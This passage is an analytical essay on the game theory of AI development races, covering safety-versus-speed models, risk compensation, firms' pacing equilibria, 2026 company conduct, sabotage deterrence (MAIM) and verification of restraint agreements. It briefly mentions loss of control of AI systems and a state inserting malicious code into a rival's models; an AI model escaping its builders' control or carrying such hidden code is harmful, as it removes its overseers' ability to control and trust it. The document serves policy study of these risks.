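When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, extra teams weaken each team's reason to be careful, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by making its own system more dangerous. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such win is worth es more than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). When capabilities are public, extra teams instead do harm by narrowing the average gap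 between the best two.

More teams can also make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams skimp most on safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. That becomes less likely as more teams join. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when skimping on safety will help them. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win anyway, so it loses little by taking extra risk. A team that sees a rival close behind has to skimp even if both are very capable. In the last row, however, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent, because a team that can see it has a clear lead can be careful and still expect to win.

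These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to allow for luck. They had states in mind, but the calculation is the same for companies. If k is a competitor's capability minus its safety, the first competitor wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

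where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

In the plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, luck matters enough that a close rival has little to gain by skimping, and the benefit of revealing large gaps is greater. Whether companies should publish their capabilities therefore depends partly on how often a small lead decides the race.

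Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories made missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States sped up because it wrongly thought it was behind, but the example is less informative about whether it also took fewer precautions.

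The extended model can also let the loser's system cause a disaster. If both systems contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, the level of safety each side chooses when neither knows its own or its rival's capability can fall by 45 per cent. Each side still gives up the same speed for its precautions, but those precautions now protect it from only half of the danger. When each side could choose whether to build, a dangerous second system was a reason to stay out of the race. Here neither side can stay out, and the same danger leads each to take fewer precautions.

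### When safety research makes a race riskier

Better safety research can encourage a company to release a more dangerous system. Suppose a company can release a powerful system now or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful system would earn it 10 units more, a disaster would cost it 100 units, and the weaker system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The company does better with the powerful system only if that system's risk is below 11 per cent. If safety research cut that risk from 15 to 8 per cent, the company would do better to switch to the powerful system, which would raise the chance of a disaster from 1 to 8 per cent.

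If the powerful system has a 12 per cent risk, the company releases the weaker one, which has a risk of 1 per cent. If research then lowers the powerful system's risk to 10 per cent, the company releases that system instead, and the danger rises from 1 per cent to 10. The research would have to bring the powerful system's risk below 1 per cent to make people safer.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, their model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. It occurs when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest version. If the powerful system in the example earned the company an extra 15 instead of 10, the company would already release it at a risk of 12 per cent, and the same research would make everyone safer. So safety research is more likely to reduce the danger when competition has already driven companies to use their most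 dangerous systems.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A highly adversarial laggard that is not too far behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that a close race is the most dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Its teams choose only how much speed to trade for safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, competitors can also wait and learn, and a laggard that catches up has learned more about how to use the technology safely.

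Some experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han found that people who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier actions.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the payoffs of this game. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. An unsafe choice earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe choice earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. Since both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe, a single round is a deadlock. The only drawback of an unsafe choice is a risk to the player's own company that accumulates over the race. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people behave when a disaster would also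 destroy their rival.

### Developers who copy whoever is winning

Companies may imitate successful rivals instead of working out the best response to them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that do this. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything they have earned.

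Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the race is short, and the final prize matters much more than income along the way. If everyone is unsafe, developers collect prizes 1.5 times as fast but keep them only if no disaster occurs. A disaster risk of one third offsets the extra speed. Above one third, all developers would do better if everyone were safe.

But unsafe developers can still spread at higher risks, as the risk-dominance calculation from the stag hunt shows. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, an average of three quarters if each is equally likely. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of one quarter. Allowing for speed, an unsafe developer does better when 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 0.25, which means a risk below 78 per cent.

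When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers copy each other's unsafe practices, which makes them all worse off. At a risk of 60 per cent, each earns 40 per cent less than if all were safe. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps in this range, but that enforcing safety below it would slow useful innovation. Above it, developers choose safety anyway.

The argument against regulation at lower risks is based only on the developers' earnings. If a disaster also harmed customers or the public, a government would have reason to enforce safety even when the risk was well below 33 per cent.

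Safe and conditionally safe developers do better in a longer race, because income from each round then counts for more than the final prize. In the paper's example, with the risk held at 60 per cent, they outperform unsafe developers in a long race, while unsafe developers take over in a short one. Companies that come to believe AGI is near may therefore start skimping on safety, even if the technology has become no more dangerous.

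### How much of the speed comes from the race?

The models above are about precautions, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds the companies' safety effort constant and asks how fast they would develop AI. In his model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous systems arrive.

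The racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they kept racing but each had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk would fall only to 53.6 per cent.

Gan separates two reasons for going too fast. Each company wants to win the prize, and each counts only its own share of the harm that its speed adds. At racing speed, delaying by one more month would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. If companies were driven only by impatience and disregard for harm to rivals, they would refuse that delay only if it lowered the chance by less than about 0.2 points, so the contest for the prize must account for the rest of their unwillingness to wait.

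This conclusion depends on Gan's starting assumptions. He assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The 75 per cent figure for the risk at full speed is a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that risk is 25 per cent instead, the contest's average share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule falls from 65 to 44 per cent. If it is below about 11.8 per cent, no contest, however strong, can explain the speed he assumes.

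In the model, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, more competitors generally increase the danger. The model also implies that one careful company achieves much less than a shared rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

The two models seem to disagree about openness. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the common pace. In *Racing to the Precipice*, equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions at all. But a team in that model can still get ahead by skimping on precautions, whereas in Gan's ideal case its rivals would immediately benefit from any advance it made. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish.

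### Could companies slow down without a rule?

Gan's companies choose one pace and keep to it, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a steady rate. The firms face no risk while their most advanced system stays at or below it. If the system rises above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

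Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race, and by 10 per cent if both keep pace with safety. If racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms do better by keeping pace once that risk is above 10 per cent, the difference between the two growth rates. If the risk were 9 per cent a year, two firms that cared only about profit would both rather race. The model leaves out harm to customers and everyone else, who might prefer that the firms keep pace with safety.

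In Fudenberg and Koh's main analysis, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both can be equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but even if safety could advance almost as fast as the firms can, both firms might still race at some levels of risk.

They also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm can hide its progress for six months. If it secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety, it gains a lead worth three months of work at top speed before the rival can respond. If it could hide its progress for longer, its lead would be larger.

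Knowing more about a rival can therefore make companies either more reckless or more careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once, and those that know more about their rivals can better judge when to skimp on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can see a rival speed up and respond, so the rival gains less from speeding up. Openness would lose most of this benefit if a small secret lead could end the race before anyone responded.

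### What companies did in 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 is hard to match to a single game, because we can see what a company did in the situation it faced but not what it would have done if its rivals had behaved differently.

In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. If its rivals were going to continue, both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt predict this decision, because in both games the best response to rivals who race is to race. The decision is therefore evidence only against a harmony game, in which a company would pause whatever the others did. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves little, so even a company worried about the risks has a reason to make its pause conditional on what its rivals do.

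Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support, and Altman made a matching pledge. An offer to slow down if others do is the natural strategy in a stag hunt. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so they would call for it too, even if they planned to cheat. Critics of government intervention see another possible motive, because intervention could protect the leading companies' profits.

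We could learn more from a company's attitude to binding rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that would break a voluntary promise should still welcome a rule that binds everyone. In a deadlock, it should oppose the rule because it prefers the race. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dissented from the calls to slow down, which fits a deadlock better than a stag hunt. He may also think the danger is small, or that American restraint would help foreign competitors. Rendall and colleagues note that in August he had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

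The July letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The signatories were not companies giving up a lead, so the letter doesn't show which game the companies were playing. It could still affect the game if it persuaded the government to act or made companies expect the government to act.

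OpenAI's training pauses and its shelving of a planned release look like restraint by one side, which neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt predicts if rivals keep racing. But a company can have reasons to wait that don't require trusting its competitors. If waiting loses it 4 units to its rivals but lowers the chance of a 100-unit loss from a failure by 5 percentage points, its expected loss falls by 5 units, so it should wait even if nobody else does. The pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also allows a firm that is ahead to pause until safety or its rival catches up.

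Six leading AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. He expects it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. Companies in any of these games could have signed such an agreement, so the signatures are little evidence of their motives.

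Stronger commercial incentives could change the payoffs of the race. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage says that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. In another chapter, Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies could profit from joining common standards if governments paid more for compliant systems or kept noncompliant ones out of valuable markets.

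Suppose a company that holds back gets a government contract worth 1.5, added to its payoffs from the original prisoner's dilemma. If its rival also holds back, the company gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 by holding back and 1 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 by holding back and −1 by racing. Holding back is better either way, so the companies no longer need to trust each other. But a foreign company that can't win the contract still has the old payoffs, so it will race.

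## Can threats to sabotage AI projects replace retaliation?

A government has little legal power over AI companies in a rival country, but it may be able to damage their data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this possibility, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). In their theory, if one state tries to get sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, none of them tries.

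Under MAIM, the side that is behind can stop the leader, a choice that the race models left out. In Tan's model, a side can only lead or follow, and a follower suffers if the leader's system fails.

### What would lead to sabotage

Sabotage would begin when a rival seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence, before it had used the system against anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that other states would feel threatened because the builders could dominate everyone else if they kept control of the system, and the system itself could endanger everyone if they didn't. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* links the fear of domination to the prospect of an intelligence explosion.

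A state would start with covert interference, such as degrading the computations that train a model. It could then move to open cyberattacks, and would physically attack data centres only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the AI chip supply to the most extreme options, and notes that states have sabotaged nuclear programmes before.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of their case in TIME, more cautiously predicts that MAIM will become the default once governments recognise the possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks.

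They also set conditions for keeping the arrangement stable. States should tell each other what conduct would provoke what response, so that nobody attacks ordinary AI services or mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should build their largest data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also let rivals see enough of their projects to know they aren't seeking a monopoly.

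### Stopping the winner before it wins

A state retaliates after an attack, so its retaliation doesn't have to protect anyone from it. A few surviving weapons may be enough to leave the attacker worse off than if it hadn't attacked. Sabotage, however, has to succeed before the rival finishes its system.

The RAND political scientist Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to carry one out against the other's AI projects.

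Invented numbers can illustrate how reliable sabotage must be to deter a bid for superintelligence. Suppose a bid costs 2 and is worth 10 if it succeeds, and let d be the chance that a rival detects and disables it. The expected payoff from bidding is 10(1 − d) − 2, which is negative only if d is above 0.8. If a failed bid also brought a penalty of 10, such as the loss of trade or other assets, the expected payoff would be 10(1 − d) − 10d − 2, and the threat would deter the bid once d was above 0.4.

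In general, for a prize V, a cost I and a penalty P, the threat deters when

d > (V − I)/(V + P).

This is the earlier condition for deterring a first strike, with sabotage in place of retaliation. If P is 100, the figure used earlier for nuclear retaliation, a 7 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter the bid. If sabotage is the only threat, the chance of failure must be above 80 per cent, because the state that makes the bid risks only what it spent on the project.

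In the formula, a sabotaged project is worth nothing. If sabotage only delays the project and the state still gets half the prize, the payoff from bidding is 8 − 5d, which is positive even when sabotage is certain. Adding the penalty of 10 deters the bid only if d is above 53 per cent. MAIM therefore works much better if a delay gives the rival time to catch up.

Brams treated the threat of retaliation as uncertain. The threat of sabotage is easier to believe in one respect, because a state that sabotages a rival in time can still save its own independence.

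### How would a rival know when to attack?

A nuclear attack on a city is unmistakable, but AI capabilities grow by degrees. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers a case in which the United States leads and China may sabotage its AI projects. Delaney doubts that any definite point would justify an attack. Even the point at which AI systems begin to speed up AI research is vague. The United States could also expand its computing power and training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

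In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM on similar grounds, arguing that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr repeats this argument in a later essay. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that such progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

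Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia, for example, is probably more careful with its aircraft near NATO countries because it doesn't know exactly when they would shoot one down. Delaney also argues that a state that starts with minor sabotage shows its rival where the limits are, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile.

But the methods a rival can use while it is still unsure may be too weak to deter. Suppose a successful bid would reduce the rival's payoff by 10. A cyberattack reduces its payoff by 0.5 and has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project. A missile strike reduces it by 5, including the risk of a wider war, and has an 85 per cent chance of stopping the project.

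A cyberattack is worthwhile once the rival thinks the project is more than 17 per cent likely to be a real bid, and a missile strike is better only above 82 per cent. Between those figures, the rival would choose the cyberattack, which has a 30 per cent chance of success. That is too low to deter a bid in the illustration, where the chance needed is 80 per cent without a penalty and 40 per cent with one. The missile strike would be enough to deter a bid, but only if the state making the bid expected its rival to become almost certain in time that the bid was real.

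False alarms are the other danger. A state that acts when it sees a 17 per cent chance of a real threat would hit an innocent project about five times in six. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and colleagues propose openness about large projects. A state that could tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research would attack fewer ordinary projects by mistake and could threaten real bids more credibly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also makes stability depend on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. But the more openness MAIM needs, the more it depends on agreed means of checking, and the less rivals can maintain it by threats alone.

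### Projects that are hard to stop

A state that expects sabotage can protect its project, for example by putting data centres underground or spreading training over many sites. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that underground data centres would take years longer to build and cost far more. Rivals could sabotage them during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff could still do so after they were finished. Delaney adds that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places, and that China might make the United States reluctant to trust American models with military tasks by inserting malicious code into them, or by claiming to have done so.

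A rival that sabotaged a bunker during construction would have to attack when it was least sure what the bunker was for. An unfinished bunker is weaker evidence of a bid for dominance than a training run, because a state might build one only to protect its ordinary AI services.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about a project that can resist hackers and saboteurs but not missiles. They think better AI surveillance may make covert sabotage infeasible. That would leave missile attacks as the only threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. In the illustration, the rival prefers sabotage when its level of suspicion is between 17 and 82 per cent. Without that option, it would do nothing until it was 59 per cent sure, after which a missile strike would be worthwhile.

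Wohlstetter argued that states relying on retaliation make a crisis safer by protecting their weapons, but protecting AI projects weakens MAIM. Delaney therefore says that supporters of MAIM should oppose raising AI companies to the highest of the five security levels. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Both aims are possible only if companies' security can stop criminals but still leaves openings for the most capable states.

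A leader may also finish before anyone stops it. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a side that reached superintelligence before being hit could then prevent the attack. Suppose that, once a bid becomes recognisable, the rival has a 15 per cent chance each month of detecting and disabling it. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 2, as before:

| Time from recognisable bid to success | Chance of being stopped (d) | Deterred without a penalty? | Deterred with a penalty of 10? |
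|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 86% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 months | 62% | No | Yes |
| 3 months | 39% | No | No |

An intelligence explosion would thus weaken MAIM in the case its proponents designed it for. Delaney thinks the early stages would probably take long enough for China to notice, but he accepts that a breakthrough could take it by surprise. But if progress were slow enough, China could keep up and would not need to attack.

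Mazarr believes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give anyone absolute dominance. If he is right, the case for MAIM is weaker, but a leader is also less likely to become suddenly immune to attack, which undercuts the objection that it could reach superintelligence before rivals can stop it.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

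Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. If China expects this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. If they do, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

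Raising each of these estimates by 10 percentage points gives a result of 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 gives 15. The second claim also requires actual attacks, whereas the most successful deterrence would need none. Delaney says that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to give in, it might do best not to race. His 25 per cent may therefore leave out some of the cases in which MAIM works best.

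Nuclear weapons affect the first two claims. If China's nuclear forces would survive whatever an American ASI could do, as Fearon expects, China has less to fear from losing the race and less reason to sabotage the leader. American nuclear forces also make it dangerous for China to attack data centres on American soil. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the United States might mistake a limited attack for a much larger one. The conditions Hendrycks and colleagues set, such as remote data centres and agreed responses, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

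China might also hold back if it trusted the United States not to abuse its lead. Delaney sees the same difficulty here that Fearon found with rising powers, because the usual international pressures would no longer constrain a country that dominated all others. One option is to build American AI systems so that they refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and refuse to help build AI without that rule. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself this way. A dominant United States might still leave China alone, because it could lose trade or even a few cities in a confrontation.

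The last claim depends partly on domestic politics. Delaney argues that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but also that hawks could portray any concession as weakness. The government could avoid that charge by saying it was slowing down for its own safety reasons. This would be easier if China offered to slow down too. The United States would be much more likely to escalate if China attacked American projects while its own raced ahead.

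The United States may also think China is bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little result. China could make its threat more credible with small attacks. But Delaney says opponents of MAIM might recommend publicly promising severe retaliation for any attack, and a country that had done so would find it harder to ignore even small ones.

### Sabotage as the outcome of the game

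Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will stop rivals from racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that rivals may end up sabotaging each other constantly. He models the race between the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's dominant choice.

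As an invented example, suppose two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1.

This would undermine MAIM, which requires states to attack only rivals that bid for dominance. In the earlier illustration, a bid with an 85 per cent chance of being stopped has an expected payoff of −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from holding back. But a state that expects to lose 1 to sabotage even when it holds back does better to make the bid.

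Root then adds "wonder weapons," destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that they strengthen the incentives to compete. In the example, suppose each undisturbed project has a 10 per cent chance per round of producing a weapon that lets its owner take 20 from the rival, and that sabotage prevents this. If neither country sabotages the other, the expected gains and losses cancel out and each still gets 3. If only one does, it now gets 6 and the other gets −2.

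Root finds that repeated play also makes the competition worse, even though the prospect of future punishment can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The example suggests one way cooperation could fail. If both countries would respond to any sabotage with sabotage in every later round, a country that strikes first loses 2 in each of those rounds. Without wonder weapons it gains only 1 at once, so it cooperates if it values a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as the same payoff now. With wonder weapons it gains 3 at once, and the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If it would normally value the next round at 90 per cent but sees an even chance that a decisive weapon will end the game before then, the figure falls to 45 per cent and cooperation breaks down.

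Pre-emptive strikes are the third addition to Root's models that increases instability. A successful strike can leave the victim unable to punish in later rounds, as in Fearon's gunslinger example.

Cumulative shared risks, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, have the opposite effect. Root finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Suppose in the example that each country loses 4 from such dangers unless both cooperate:

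| Version of the example | Neither sabotages | Sabotage alone | Victim | Both sabotage | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With wonder weapons | 3 | 6 | −2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With wonder weapons and shared risk | 3 | 2 | −6 | −3 | Stag hunt |

Even in the last row, a country should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is less than 25 per cent likely to sabotage it. Cooperation becomes the risk-dominant choice only if the shared loss exceeds 6. A small yearly danger can add up to this size.

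The shared loss discourages sabotage in this example because sabotage makes that loss more likely. If sabotage instead reduced the risk by slowing a dangerous project, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend, a larger shared loss would give each country another reason to sabotage its rival. The effect of the shared loss therefore depends on whether attacks make AI development safer or only more secretive and hurried.

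### Riding out the race

Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium, the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, avoid falling far behind, and protect its AI systems and wider society against attack. A state that can absorb an attack and respond has less reason to fear a rival's lead.

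*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. It proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

This kind of protection reduces the fear of attack, but it also removes the restraint that MAIM was meant to provide. If a protected project has only a 30 per cent chance of being stopped, the bid in the illustration is worthwhile even with a penalty of 10. Mazarr's plan includes work on keeping AI under control, but a promise not to attack a rival's project offers no protection if the builders lose control of their AI.

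The better approach therefore depends on how likely a fast race is to end in loss of control. Delaney compares a future in which MAIM slows both countries with one in which the United States races alone. Suppose the chance of keeping control of AI is 90 per cent after a long slowdown and 70 per cent without one, and that nuclear war and loss of control both have no value. An American who values a future shared with China at 80 per cent of an American-led one should prefer MAIM only if its risk of nuclear war is below 3 per cent. One who values the two futures equally could accept a risk up to 22 per cent. If the chance of keeping control without a slowdown were only 30 per cent, even the first American could accept a risk up to 58 per cent.

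## What would make mutual restraint between states hold?

In Delaney's comparison, the threat of sabotage slows both countries down. They could also agree to slow down, but the agreement would last only if each did better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### Assurance and enforcement

What an agreement needs in order to hold depends on the game. With a shared danger of 30, the model by Abraham and colleagues is a stag hunt, in which a country gets 60 from mutual restraint and only 50 from accelerating alone. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if its rival holds back, but it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below one-third.

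Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is accelerating, and then an inspection that would detect an accelerating rival 80 per cent of the time finds nothing. The chance falls to 17 per cent, and the country can hold back. With these numbers, any inspection that detects more than half of all cheating is good enough. The agreement can hold without punishment because it lacked only assurance about the rival.

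If the shared danger is only 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates alone gets 70, instead of the 60 it gets when both hold back, so the agreement needs enforcement. No court can punish the United States or China, so the other party has to do it. If the rival finds out in time to accelerate as well, the cheater gets 50 instead of 70. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than restraint once the chance of timely detection is above 50 per cent.

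Some people who object to a pause overlook this difference. In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replying that a unilateral moratorium would hand "an enormous advantage to China." This is a reason not to stop alone, but it counts against a mutual pause only if neither side can check on the other.

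### Could a state break out?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy. A state could abandon the agreement, race through an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage before anyone caught up.

His objection is about timing, which was also a weakness of MAIM. If a rival again has a 15 per cent chance each month of detecting the attempt, the total chance of detection takes a little over four months to reach the 50 per cent that the prisoner's dilemma above requires, so a state gains from cheating only if it can finish sooner. An agreement that stops both countries far from superintelligence is therefore safer than one that stops them just short of it. This calculation is optimistic, because a rival that detects the attempt in the last month can't do much about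 it.

Aschenbrenner proposed instead that the United States build a large lead, use part of it for safety work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this, since a team that is well ahead can take more precautions. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan assumes China won't start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

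Tan thinks verification would help early in a race but could do harm at the end. While monitoring shows that the rival is years from deploying, the leader can take its time. Once monitoring shows that the leader is about to deploy, the rival may rush out an unsafe system.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe reduces each side's payoff by 20, and deploying reduces a side's own by 1. The leader's system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the laggard's hurried one 60 per cent. If the laggard lets the leader deploy, it expects −4. If it deploys first, it expects 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, so it deploys a system with a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If whoever came second received 8 per cent of the prize, the laggard would do better to wait. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a way to share the prize.

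### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and it is used throughout both the armed forces and the wider economy. To check whether a state was keeping an agreement, inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which would also reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets.

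Nuclear inspections have less of this problem. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept intrusive visits. Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because of this difference.

Inspections can break an agreement that both sides want, because they expose secrets. In the stag hunt above, suppose this exposure lowers each country's payoff from keeping the agreement from 60 to 60 − s. A country that expels the inspectors and accelerates while its rival still holds back gets 50, so the agreement survives only if s is below 10. If the rival would respond at once by accelerating too, the country that left would get 30, and the agreement could survive with s as high as 30.

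Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or give explanations of their decisions that people can check. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe cite long-range missiles as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos for protection and space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. These choices made missiles and space rockets easy to tell apart, although arms control was not the reason for them.

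The cartel would do more to limit AI-enabled weapons than to slow a race to AGI. A state could cheat by leaving off the watermark, so a missing watermark would prove little. Vaynman and Volpe would rely on audits to detect such cheating. But a rule that separates military AI from civilian AI doesn't address the danger that a civilian system could also escape its builders' control.

### What could inspectors count?

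Other proposals would measure the resources that go into AI without reading the code. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and looking for the energy use of large data centres. Tan lists monitoring built into the hardware, along with compulsory safety audits by independent organisations. Abraham and colleagues mention a more intrusive idea from earlier papers, which is to give an international consortium real-time access to the most advanced models.

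Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest against this last kind of access. Counting chips reveals much less, but it doesn't show what the chips are used for. An agreement might therefore have to limit total computing power, which would also restrict harmless uses.

Counting chips may not work for long either. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build ASI on widely available hardware. If the computing power needed to build ASI halved every year, then after about five years a hidden data centre one-thirtieth of the original size would be enough.

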